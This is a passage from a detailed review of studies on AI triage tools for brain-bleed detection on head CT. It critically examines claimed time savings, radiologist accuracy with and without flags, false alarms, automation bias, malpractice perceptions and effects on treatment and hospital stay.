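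The trial's estimate is very imprecise. With standard deviations of 143 and 193 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the saving is roughly −3 to 121 minutes. The result was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The standard deviations are also larger than the means, so a few scans had very long delays. One scan delayed by ten hours adds almost 11 minutes to the average of a group of 56, so a few such scans being assigned to the hidden group by chance could produce much of the difference.

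Radiologists in Seoul clearly acted on the scores shown in their worklist. Kim, Jang and colleagues studied HyperInsight-ICH at the hospital that later compared four tools (*Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow*, 2025). From 5 January 2024, the worklist showed a score from 0 to 100 for each scan, and two general radiologists, who did not know about the study, could use it to decide which scan to open next. The researchers compared 541 scans from the five weeks before that date with 415 from the five weeks after.

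On a typical day with about 12 scans, the median position of a bleed in the reading order moved from 7.25 to 1.5. The average share of bleeds that the radiologists read in the first quarter of the day's list rose from 49% to 76%. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they correctly read all six scans that the software got wrong.

The radiologists seem to have done more than move the suspected bleeds to the front of the list. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when scans are read exactly in order of arrival and about 0 when reading order is unrelated to arrival order, fell from 0.61 to 0.01. Moving two bleeds to the front of a list of 12 would have lowered it only to about 0.43. The radiologists may have sorted the whole list by score, although the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 10 is of little use for judging which of two clear scans is more urgent.

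These results support reordering the worklist, but they do not rule out a benefit from marking scans. No study has compared the two directly by randomly assigning radiologists to a marked or a reordered worklist.

### What else changes before and after

Wismüller and Stockmaster randomised the flags because a before-and-after comparison also captures changes in staffing, working arrangements and patients. Checking reporting times for patients without a bleed is one way to detect such changes. If those times also fall, something other than reordering must have changed.

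The Seoul study fails this check when turnaround is measured in minutes. Mean turnaround to the final report fell by less than 10 hours for scans with a bleed (from 1,452 to 870 minutes) and by 15 hours for those without (from 2,084 to 1,184 minutes). The paper also gives an overall mean of 1,610 minutes before installation, but the two groups together average about 2,000. Kim, Jang and colleagues recognised that other factors affect turnaround, so they relied on daily reading order.

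Reading order is less affected by changes in workload, but it can't be converted directly into minutes saved. Moving up almost six places would save about an hour if each scan took 10 minutes and the radiologist read nothing else in between, but these radiologists also read scans of other parts of the body. Even after the tool was installed, the final report on a bleed took 14.5 hours on average, so emergency doctors presumably acted on something earlier, such as their own look at the images.

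*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) compared 283 patients from June 2020, before a teleradiology network introduced a triage tool, with 289 from June 2021, when the radiologists could see its output. In both groups, 12% of patients had a bleed. The mean time from a scan's arrival in the archive to its assessment fell by 13.7 minutes, and report turnaround fell by 26.6 minutes. Both reductions were statistically significant, but other changes between the two periods could have contributed to them.

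Time to assessment fell by 31.4 minutes for patients with a bleed, but this reduction was not statistically significant. So few patients had a bleed that they account for less than 4 of the 13.7 minutes saved on average across all patients. Time to assessment must therefore have fallen by an average of about 11 minutes for patients without a bleed. The difference between the two groups' reductions, about 20 minutes, is a fairer estimate of the flags' effect, but it is based on about 35 bleeds in each period.

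The other half of the fall in turnaround time came between assessment and report, an interval that reordering the worklist does not affect. June 2020 was also early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when staffing and the mix of patients may have been unusual. Three of the seven investigators worked for CINA's maker, Avicenna.AI.

Seyam and colleagues compared the year before their Basel hospital installed Aidoc's tool in November 2019 with the year after. The tool showed a pop-up with the suspicious image but did not reorder the worklist. Mean report turnaround was 60 minutes before installation and 63 minutes after, according to Yee's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*.

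Radiologists there phone emergency doctors with the result before writing the report, so the researchers also measured the time from scan to call. This addresses the complaint Aidoc later made about the Alabama study.

| Mean time from the scan, in minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist communicates a bleed | 70 (54–85) | 63 (55–71) |
| The same, in working hours | 96 (68–123) | 78 (63–93) |
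| The same, acute bleeds only | 73 (49–97) | 58 (48–68) |
| Emergency department requests a specialist | 166 (98–233) | 163 (55–272) |
| Emergency visit ends, bleed ruled out | 175 (160–191) | 164 (155–173) |
| The same, in working hours | 205 (180–230) | 167 (154–181) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All three communication times fell, but the decreases could easily be due to chance, and the request for a specialist came hardly any sooner. The clearest improvement was for patients without a bleed who were seen during working hours, whose visits became 38 minutes shorter. A pop-up alert for suspected bleeds is unlikely to have caused this, since these patients had no bleed.

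Seyam and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic may have affected the times. The groups also differ oddly in size, with 1,433 patients in the first year and 3,017 in the second, although the share with a bleed was almost identical. The hospital had given radiologists no standard procedure for responding to a flag. The researchers expect a larger effect with one but did not test this.

### Scans already ordered as urgent

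Ginat compared flagged and unflagged scans in different parts of the University of Chicago's hospital between May 2020 and February 2021 to test whether a scan's existing priority limits the gain from triage. Aidoc's tool moved flagged scans up the worklist and showed a pop-up. The table gives the waiting time until one of five participating radiologists opened the scan.

| | Flagged scans | Median wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged | Mean wait, unflagged | Mean wait, flagged |
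|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 | 16 min | 14 min | 85 min | 72 min |
| Inpatient | 1,457 | 298 min | 298 min | 390 min | 352 min |
| Outpatient | 39 | 326 min | 35 min | 674 min | 70 min |

Radiologists opened half of the unflagged emergency scans within 16 minutes, which left little time to save. They opened flagged emergency scans about 13 minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 38 minutes saved to 13 minutes lost. Among inpatients, the median wait did not change, so the 38-minute difference in the mean came from scans with longer waits. Waits fell much more for outpatients, whose scans radiologists normally leave until last.

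O'Neill and colleagues also found that reordering shortened the wait for every class of order, but most for scans that doctors had ordered as routine. Urgency has the most direct support of the proposed explanations for the differing results, because two studies compared classes of order within the same hospital.

A difference in timing between flagged and unflagged scans may have causes other than the flag. A doctor who suspects a bleed may phone the radiologist to have the scan read sooner, and that scan is also more likely to be flagged. Ginat found that the difference varied widely between the five radiologists. Some took longer to open flagged scans than unflagged ones, possibly because the patients with flagged scans had several injuries and needed several scans read together.

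Aidoc's *AI driven triage of intracranial hemorrhage on ED head CT* summarises a larger study of 14,707 emergency head CTs from three hospitals over 12 months. The study excluded scans taken at night, when radiologists had no access to the tool. A pop-up showed radiologists key images from each flagged scan. They opened scans with a newly detected bleed after a mean of 12.9 minutes, compared with 15.7 minutes for unflagged scans and 16.2 minutes for falsely flagged scans.

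If the flag alone had led to scans being read sooner, this should have happened with false flags too. Aidoc takes the difference as evidence that radiologists used the alerts to put high-risk cases first. To do that, they would have had to recognise the false flags from the preview images. Phone calls about the sicker patients would produce the same pattern. The study has no period without the tool, so it cannot show which explanation accounts for the gain, which was under three minutes.

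The most frequently quoted saving in reporting time comes from scans that doctors had ordered as routine. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, tested an in-house algorithm, not an FDA-cleared product, at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. Between January and March 2017, the algorithm checked 347 routine head CTs of inpatients and outpatients and changed 94 of them to "stat", the hospital's label for urgent scans. Emergency scans were already stat by default, so the algorithm could not raise their priority.

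Radiologists interpreted the scans upgraded from routine to stat after a median of 19 minutes and the remaining routine scans after 512. This comparison mostly measures how much faster Geisinger reads stat scans than routine ones, and it does not predict a time saving in an emergency department. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites it as a reduction in detection time from 512 to 19 minutes, without mentioning that the scans were originally routine.

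Radiologists reported a bleed on 60 of the 94 scans whose priority the algorithm raised, but only five were new bleeds in outpatients. The benefit to an individual outpatient can still be large. One 88-year-old woman taking the anticoagulant warfarin had been confused for a week, and her doctor had ordered a routine scan. The algorithm raised its priority, a radiologist found a bleed within 39 minutes, and doctors reversed the drug's effect.

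Neither the Geisinger study nor Ginat's examined whether the delay to unflagged scans harmed patients, as *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) points out.

### Time of day

Results differ on whether flags help more by day or by night. In the teleradiology network, the time to assessment fell by 26 minutes overnight, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the average reduction across the whole day. In Basel, communication time fell more during working hours. Ginat found the biggest differences among emergency scans between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. and between 10 a.m. and noon, especially at weekends.

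None of these patterns is strong evidence. The overnight figure from the teleradiology network covers all patients, most of whom had no bleed, and compares the same two months of 2020 and 2021. The Basel differences could be due to chance. Ginat singled out certain hours from a set of emergency scans that showed no significant difference overall, and some hours will look better than others by chance.

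Staffing may affect the time saved more than the hour does. Ginat notes that overnight emergency radiologists in Chicago read only emergency scans and the occasional urgent inpatient scan, while daytime neuroradiologists also read routine ones. Triage would therefore save less time at night, contrary to part of Ginat's result. The FDA's study of lung clots at the same university found that triage clearly saved time only during working hours, when the queue was busiest.

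### Length of the queue

The queueing model predicts larger time savings where scans wait longer, but none of these haemorrhage studies shows how the saving changed with the number of scans waiting. O'Neill and colleagues adjusted for the queue, but this gives only an average effect across busy and quiet days. As an indirect check, the table orders the results by the time without a visible flag. All figures are means except Geisinger's, which are medians.

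| Study and patients | How the flag worked | Compared with | Time measured | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, all orders | Reordering | Unflagged scans | Waiting time, adjusted for the queue | 15.5 min | 12.0 min |
| Aidoc's summary, emergency | Pop-up | Unflagged scans | Waiting time | 15.7 min | 12.9 min |
| Seyam and colleagues, emergency | Pop-up | Earlier year | Time to communicate a bleed | 70 min | 63 min |
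| Ginat, emergency | Reordering and pop-up | Unflagged scans | Waiting time | 85 min | 72 min |
| Wismüller and Stockmaster, emergency and inpatient | Mark | Flags hidden at random | Time to first report | 132 min | 73 min |
| Savage and colleagues, all adults | Pop-up | Earlier months | Report turnaround | 147.1 min | 149.9 min |
| Arbabshirani and colleagues, routine | Upgrade to stat | Scans not upgraded | Time to interpretation | 512 min | 19 min |
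| Ginat, outpatient | Reordering and pop-up | Unflagged scans | Waiting time | 674 min | 70 min |
| Kim, Jang and colleagues, first scans | Score in worklist | Earlier weeks | Time to final report | 1,452 min | 870 min |

The differences are generally larger where the times in the fifth column are longer, as the model predicts. But the studies with the longest times also involved routine orders or reports finished the next day, so the table cannot separate the effect of queue length from the effects of these factors. Alabama is the exception, with a turnaround of almost two and a half hours and no time saved. Either the pop-up did not change the reading order or much of that time was not spent in the queue, and Savage and colleagues' turnaround figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

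Radiologists also disagree about how common long queues are. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage*, Tanwar and Bodduluri argue that practices already provide 24-hour cover and that long worklists are becoming less common. This is their argument against triage tools rather than a measured result. Waits have lengthened for outpatients, at least. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) reports that the time from imaging to interpretation rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024 in an analysis of 2.9 million Medicare scans and other imaging tests. Flags have shown the largest differences for outpatients, but few outpatients have an unsuspected bleed, and Geisinger's algorithm found five in eleven weeks.

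## How radiologists read when the software has flagged a scan

A flag can change how a radiologist reads a scan as well as when. A radiologist who knows that a scan has been flagged may find a thin subdural haematoma that they would otherwise have missed. If the flag is false, the radiologist may spend an extra minute searching or report a bleed that isn't there. If a scan has no flag, the radiologist may search it less carefully and miss a bleed. Overall accuracy figures for radiologists using a tool combine all of these effects, so a gain from one can hide a loss from another.

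### Bleeds that the reader would have missed

Several studies have counted the missed bleeds that a tool could have caught. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues ran Aidoc's tool in parallel with routine work and hid its results from the radiologists. The tool flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that residents had missed: three small patches of subarachnoid blood, an acute subdural, a bleed in the brain tissue and blood left from an operation. The residents had found 47 of the 53 bleeds that the tool missed. The tool also raised 101 false flags, about 17 for each bleed it could have added to the residents' findings.

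The ratio of false flags to extra bleeds found was much better in the Berlin network. Kundisch and colleagues ran the same company's tool on scans that radiologists had already reported, and found 29 bleeds that only the software had flagged and 33 that appeared only in the reports. The software raised 88 false flags, about three per extra bleed. The Berlin radiologists missed an estimated 10.9% of bleeds, against 3.6% for the Geneva residents, so there were more missed bleeds for the software to detect. The software also falsely flagged a smaller share of clear scans in Berlin (1.9%) than in Geneva (5.6%).

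None of these radiologists saw a flag, so the counts show only how the software could have helped them. Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, tested how doctors read scans with such help. Nine doctors read 296 head CTs, 146 of which showed a bleed. They read half of the scans with the software's output and half without, and four to five weeks later they read all of them again with the halves swapped. The output gave the probability of a bleed and a heatmap of its suspected location. The software comes from the Korean company SK C&C, which also funded the study. The paper mentions no FDA clearance for it, so the results serve only as a comparison.

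The table gives error counts calculated from the published percentages. Each group of three doctors made 438 readings of scans with a bleed and 450 of scans without one.

| Readers | Missed bleeds, unaided | Missed bleeds, with software | False alarms, unaided | False alarms, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who are not radiologists | 32 | 17 | 40 | 27 |
| General radiologists | 32 | 15 | 16 | 8 |
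| Neuroradiologists | 10 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| All nine | 74 | 37 | 67 | 42 |

The nine readers missed half as many bleeds with the software. On one scan, with a little blood in the grooves over the left parietal lobe, six of them missed the bleed unaided, and all six corrected themselves when they saw the heatmap. But the readers knew nothing about the patients' symptoms, and half the scans showed a bleed. Doctors in an emergency department have more information about each patient, and far fewer of their scans show a bleed, so the gain there could be smaller.

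Radiologists do not always use the AI help available to them. Khoruzhaya and colleagues studied 67 Moscow hospitals where radiologists could consult AI output while writing their reports. The three AI products are registered in Russia, and the paper mentions no FDA clearance. Two experts reviewed 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed a bleed.

| | Software alone | Radiologists with access to the software |
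|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms | 293 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 87.3% | 99.8% |

The software had marked all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. Most were small, and others were old or lay beside signs of surgery. Consulting the output was optional, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues do not know why the radiologists did not use it in these cases. In Poitiers, Mabit and colleagues also found one missed bleed in a daytime report, written when the radiologists had access to qER's correct result.

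Khoruzhaya and colleagues stress that the radiologists and the software never missed the same bleed, and estimate that the two together could reach a sensitivity of 99.7–100%. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, one would expect them to share only half a bleed on average, so the lack of shared misses is not very surprising. The experts could also see both the report and the software's result, which may have made them less likely to find a bleed that both had missed. The Moscow radiologists already had the software, so their sensitivity of 98.9% is what the combination achieved in practice, whereas calculations like the one from Stockholm assume that the reader accepts every correct flag.

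The Moscow study had no radiologists working without the software, so it cannot show whether access improved their accuracy. The Alabama study compared periods with and without a tool and found no improvement.

### False alarms

A false mark can mislead even experienced readers. In one scan that Yun and colleagues describe, an artefact caused by the skull made a spot in the left frontal area look slightly bright. Three of the nine doctors called it a bleed when reading unaided, but six did, including a neuroradiologist, when the software had marked it. Across all the scans, however, the software reduced readers' false alarms, presumably because a negative result reassured unsure readers.

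False flags do not seem to have misled the Moscow radiologists. The published counts imply that they rejected all 293, and that their own four false alarms were on scans the software had not flagged. But the experts knew both the software's result and the radiologist's, which is a weakness here too. If a false flag had persuaded a radiologist to report a bleed, the experts would have seen that the two agreed and might have accepted the bleed as well.

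Warman, Warman and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* that three radiologists' average accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.9% when they used Caire ICH. Several of the investigators were employed by the tool's developer. The study is weak evidence because the radiologists reread the same scans after only 48 hours, and the reference standard was their own majority verdict. The figures also conflict. In one table, one reader's false alarms rose from 7 to 24 among 135 clear scans, but the reported average specificity is consistent with a fall to 2.

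The consequences of accepting a false flag depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. In Geneva, 37 of the 101 false flags were on scans of patients with a suspected stroke from a blocked artery. Doctors can treat such a stroke with a drug that dissolves clots, but not if the patient has a bleed. Pedrini and colleagues note that a false diagnosis of bleeding could lead doctors to withhold this drug, stop a patient's anticoagulants or order more scans. They add that radiologists would easily recognise most of these false flags, which were typically due to thickened dura, dense tumours, artefacts or calcium.

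Recognising a false flag still takes time. Weissflog and colleagues reported that the median reading time at the US veterans' teleradiology service was 1 minute 14 seconds longer for scans with a false flag. As with the means, the flag may not account for all of the difference.

Radiologists who use these tools every day complain mainly about false alarms. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a national network that used CINA. Only 12 considered false alerts rare enough to be acceptable, and 7 thought the tool shortened their reading. Twenty said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and some wrote that the alerts led to unnecessary consultations with colleagues. Only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first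 impression. A flag can still prompt a second look from a radiologist who doesn't trust it, but many correct flags on subtle bleeds would probably meet considerable scepticism.

### Automation bias and scans without a flag

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it: acting on a system's wrong advice, and overlooking a problem the system did not point out. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI system's annotations corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. Radiologists also have to make an effort to refute a triage flag that does not show where the suspected haemorrhage is.

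*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

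These figures do not transfer directly to head CT. The system was simulated, and the radiologists had to choose a category on a scale. A suggestion can sway that choice more easily than it could make them overlook visible blood. The effect is also not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human. It also cites evidence that wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. The concern is that a missing flag could likewise make radiologists miss a haemorrhage they would have found on their own.

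The evidence from head CT is indirect but mildly reassuring. In Moscow, the radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the software missed. At the veterans' service, the median reading took 1 minute 5 seconds longer when the tool missed a bleed, so radiologists were not hurrying through those scans. But that figure covers only bleeds that a radiologist reported, not any that went unnoticed because there was no flag. In the survey, 4 of the 65 radiologists, none of them a neuroradiologist, said they examined unflagged scans less thoroughly. The true number may be higher, since people are reluctant to admit carelessness and may not notice their own.

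A modest loss of care on unflagged scans would cancel the tool's benefit. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 6 of 100 bleeds, and a tool flags 85 of the 100, including 3 of those 6. If the radiologist accepts all three flags, only 3 bleeds go undetected, all among the 15 without a flag. But if the radiologist becomes less careful when there is no flag and misses 6 of those 15, the total is back to 6, including at least 3 that the radiologist would have caught alone. Experience would do little to correct this habit, because at a prevalence of 5%, about 99% of unflagged scans have no bleed.

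In *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings Before and After Deployment*, Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues compared reading times at Emory University in the year before and the year after the university installed a triage tool in April 2023. They timed each reading from when the radiologist opened the report until they signed it or, for a resident, filed the preliminary version.

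| Median reading time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT, attendings | 194 s | 183 s |
| Head CT, residents | 282 s | 271 s |
| Chest CT for lung clots, attendings | 352 s | 342 s |
| Chest CT for lung clots, residents | 391 s | 374 s |

All four reductions were statistically significant but were only 10 to 16 seconds. The abstract does not separate flagged from unflagged scans. In the Emory accuracy series by Chavoshi and colleagues, the tool flagged about 8% of head CTs, so a fall in the median must come mostly from scans without a flag. Radiologists may have read those faster because the software had found nothing. If so, we can't tell whether they became more efficient or less careful, because Mansuri and colleagues did not measure how many bleeds they missed. Reading may instead have become slightly faster for an unrelated reason, such as new reporting software or a change of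 staff.

### Who gains most

In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, the software roughly halved missed bleeds in every group, so readers who had missed more bleeds improved more. For every 100 bleeds, general radiologists found about four more with the software and neuroradiologists about one more. The improvement in overall accuracy was statistically significant for general radiologists and non-radiologist doctors, but not for neuroradiologists. With the software, the non-radiologists reached 95.0% accuracy, about the same as general radiologists without it (94.6%). Their improvement could matter most in hospitals where an emergency doctor acts on the images before any radiologist has seen them.

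The evidence is mixed on whether residents on night duty gain more from the software than qualified radiologists. In Berlin, residents missed an estimated 9.8% of bleeds, radiology consultants 11.4% and neuroradiologists 10.0%. The neuroradiologists' figure represents only four missed bleeds, and the groups may have read different kinds of scan. The residents there were experienced, and those in Geneva had at least a year of supervised training in body and brain CT before they reported emergency scans alone. Even the Danish first-year resident found more bleeds than the software.

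How useful a flag is probably depends more on whether anyone reads the scan again than on the first reader's rank. In Geneva, attendings corrected the residents' 12 misses when they validated the reports, so a flag would have brought six of those corrections forward. Järlevi and colleagues report that in Stockholm the second reader found 16 of the 24 bleeds that a tool had flagged and the first reader had missed. In Berlin, many of the missed bleeds seem to have been found only through the study, and more than seven months had passed by the time doctors reviewed the patients' records. A flag may therefore be more useful to a general radiologist whose night report is final than to a resident whose work an attending checks a few hours later.

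Neuroradiologists in the teleradiology survey were also the least satisfied. Twelve of the 23 agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists (p = 0.03).

### What mock jurors think of an ignored flag

A radiologist who rejects a flag leaves a record of the disagreement, which a patient's lawyer could use if the flag was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that tested how large this legal risk might be. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, which in one version was a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI.

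| What participants learned about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate was given | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that show a bleed. A hospital that knows its tool's error rates could therefore help its radiologists both when they read scans and in court.

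The same group then tested whether the order of reading matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports on 282 participants who read about a patient with a suspected stroke. AI correctly flagged a bleed on the scan, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with the flag, 52.9% did (p = 0.0002), close to the 56% for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. The study cannot separate the effect of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the flag.

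Triage puts radiologists in the less favourable position, because the flag prompts them to open the scan early. They could read every flagged scan twice, but Michael Bernstein, who worked on both experiments, told the journal AJMC (2026) that this would take longer.

The participants read short written cases, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, so the percentages are poor predictions of real verdicts. The percentages also apply to juries, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability instead.

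Fear of being sued could still change how radiologists read. In the teleradiology survey, 21 of 65 respondents felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool, and one feared that it could "frame" them. Some linked this worry to results that arrived after they had signed the report. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, another of the investigators, said that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and further tests.

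### From triage to second reading

Clearance for triage covers only the use of software to decide which scan the radiologist opens first. It does not cover use as a second reader, which checks a scan that someone has already read and should point to where the first reader may have missed something. Yun and colleagues tested a heatmap, so their results support detection aids that mark a location but provide little evidence about a worklist flag alone.

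The FDA cleared CINA for triage, but the radiologists in the teleradiology survey could view its overlays while they interpreted scans, and Del Gaizo and colleagues describe it as functioning as diagnostic support. Some respondents thought the software would be more useful if it also prioritised scans or assigned them to particular radiologists.

Triage and second reading also require different strengths. A tool that finds only large bleeds can be good at triage, because patients with large bleeds usually need treatment soonest. But it would be a poor second reader, because radiologists rarely overlook a large bleed. The bleeds they miss are mostly small, and the tools are least reliable at finding those. In Geneva, when a scan showed several types of bleeding, the software found 97.7% of bleeds and the residents found 98.5%, which left almost nothing for a second reader to add.

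The extra bleeds may also matter little to most patients. Doctors in Berlin reviewed the outcomes of the 29 patients whose bleeds the first report had missed. Two had died of unrelated causes. Sixteen would normally have spent one to three days under observation, and the doctors recalled only one patient for another scan, partly at the request of his employer's insurer. But five of the 16 were taking anticoagulants, which their doctors might have paused had they known about the bleed. The five came to no recorded harm, but the same mistake could be dangerous for other patients on these drugs.

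The case for second reading is strongest if it doesn't interrupt the radiologist. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest that radiologists could check the software's findings at the end of a shift, or at set intervals, rather than as each one arrives. Suppose a hospital scans 50 heads in a night and 5% show a bleed. With the specificity measured in Geneva, the radiologist would spend a few minutes in the morning dismissing two or three false flags. The flags could not influence the first reading, which would already be complete, though a radiologist who relied on the later check might still read less carefully. A missed bleed would be corrected some hours later, which is too late for a patient who is deteriorating but much sooner than in Berlin.

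## Effects on hospital stay, treatment and survival

An earlier report helps a patient only if the treating doctors learn of the bleed sooner, act on it sooner and give a treatment that works better when started early. Most studies of triage tools measure nothing after the report. Wismüller and Stockmaster randomised the use of flags but measured time only until doctors received the first result. Four other studies followed patients beyond that point. Hospital stays became shorter in two of them and deaths fell in a third, but other changes could explain much or all of these improvements. The fourth found no patient who clearly benefited.

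### From the report to the treatment

An earlier report may not change a patient's treatment. In the example of the woman with the headache, the flag brought her report forward from 02:53 to 02:23. This would have made no difference if the emergency doctor had already seen the blood on the images at 02:15. If the doctor was waiting for the report, they would have learned of the bleed half an hour sooner, but a thin subdural haematoma in an alert patient often needs only observation. The earlier report could help her more if she took an anticoagulant, because the doctors could reverse the drug while the bleed might still be growing.

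In Basel, Seyam and colleagues timed two of these later steps, the call to the emergency doctors and the request for a specialist. Neither happened significantly sooner with Aidoc's tool.

An alert could save more time when a patient needs a transfer to another hospital for surgery. *Optimizing Intracerebral Hemorrhage Management and Interhospital Transfer With Viz ICH Plus* (Afreen, Ezzat and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with a headache whose transfer took 101 minutes, compared with a usual time of about 200. Surgeons removed the clot, and the patient improved over the following year. This single case is weak evidence that the software saved time, because some transfers are faster than average without it.

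### How much the minutes matter

The best evidence that time matters comes from trials of lowering blood pressure. The *2025 update to European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on blood pressure management* cites a pooled analysis of four trials with 11,312 patients. Trying to bring systolic pressure below 140 mmHg within an hour reduced the odds of death or serious disability by 15% (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.78–0.91). The benefit was smaller when treatment started later, and disappeared when it started about three hours after the first symptoms.

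Much of that window has usually passed before the scan. In *Beating the clock*, a study of a Dutch stroke registry, Eurlings, Wali and colleagues (2026) found that patients given anticoagulant reversal had reached hospital a median of 78 minutes after onset. A patient who arrives then has about 100 minutes left, so a scan waiting 40 minutes in a worklist would be a serious loss.

Evidence on anticoagulant reversal comes mainly from observational studies. In *Time to Anticoagulation Reversal and Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Sheth, Solomon and colleagues followed 5,224 patients in a US registry, who received a reversal drug a median of 82 minutes after arrival. Those treated within 60 minutes had lower odds of dying in hospital or going to a hospice (odds ratio 0.82, 0.69–0.99), but the survivors' ability to function was no better. The patients treated fastest also had the most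 severe strokes, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for severity.

About 30% of the patients in the registry received the drug between 61 and 90 minutes after arrival. If reports had come 30 minutes sooner and nothing else had changed, all of these patients could have received it within an hour. Saving about three minutes, as in the reordering study by O'Neill and colleagues, would have achieved this for very few of them.

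The longest delays may also occur after the report. In the Dutch registry, patients with a bleed waited a median of 49 minutes from arrival to reversal, while patients with a blocked artery waited 28 minutes for a clot-dissolving drug. Doctors need a head CT before giving either treatment. Eurlings and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly because hospitals often keep reversal drugs in the pharmacy and staff need several minutes to prepare them. Only 54% of the patients on anticoagulants received a reversal drug.

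*Urgent Reversal of Direct Oral Anticoagulants in Critical and Life-Threatening Bleeding*, an expert consensus, suggests a scan within 25 minutes of arrival and reversal within 30. If a hospital took the full 25 minutes to scan, it would have five minutes to find the bleed and give the drug. Radiologists take 13–14 minutes to read a scan with a bleed, so the treating doctors would have to act before the report to meet the 30-minute target, whether or not an AI tool flagged the scan.

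Slowing a bleed early does not always help the patient. *Recombinant factor VIIa versus placebo for spontaneous intracerebral haemorrhage* (Broderick, Naidech and Elm, 2026) reports on FASTEST, a trial of a clotting factor given within two hours of onset. The drug slowed the bleeding, but among the 626 patients, those given it functioned no better after 180 days than those given a placebo (odds ratio 1.09, 0.79–1.51), according to epocrates' *Recombinant factor VIIa slows bleeding in intracerebral hemorrhage but not disability* (2026). An extension of the trial covers treatment within 90 minutes, or within two hours if a CT angiogram shows active bleeding.

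*AI Models for Surgical Decision Support in Spontaneous Intracerebral Hemorrhage* describes a trial in which removing certain large clots through a small opening improved recovery. Surgeons had to operate within 24 hours and aimed for about eight hours, so a few minutes' wait in the reading queue would matter little. An expanding epidural haematoma is far more urgent, but doctors usually suspect one and ask for the scan to be read immediately.

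Most of this evidence concerns spontaneous bleeding in the brain tissue, which often causes obvious signs of a stroke. Someone with an unsuspected subdural haematoma after a fall has more to gain from an AI flag, but this evidence does not show how much a few minutes matter in such cases.

### Shorter hospital stays

*Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage*, by Davis, Rao and colleagues, covers a health system that began marking suspected bleeds in January 2018. Average report turnaround fell from 75 minutes for 25,658 emergency and inpatient cases in the six months before the change to 69 minutes for 24,996 cases in the six months after.

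*Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE* (Petry, Lansky and colleagues, 2022) studied inpatients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, where Aidoc's tool alerted radiologists with a pop-up. It compared 923 patients with a bleed before the hospital introduced the software (April 2016 to April 2017) with 795 afterwards (April 2018 to April 2019), excluding the months of the introduction.

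| Average stay | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues, emergency department, bleed | 527 min | 491 min | −36 min |
| Emergency department, no bleed | 471 min | 425 min | −46 min |
| Inpatients, bleed | 18.1 days | 15.8 days | −2.3 days |
| Inpatients, no bleed | 18.4 days | 15.8 days | −2.6 days |
| Petry and colleagues, bleed | 10.92 days | 9.62 days | −1.30 days |
| Head CT, no bleed | 9.19 days | 8.73 days | −0.46 days |
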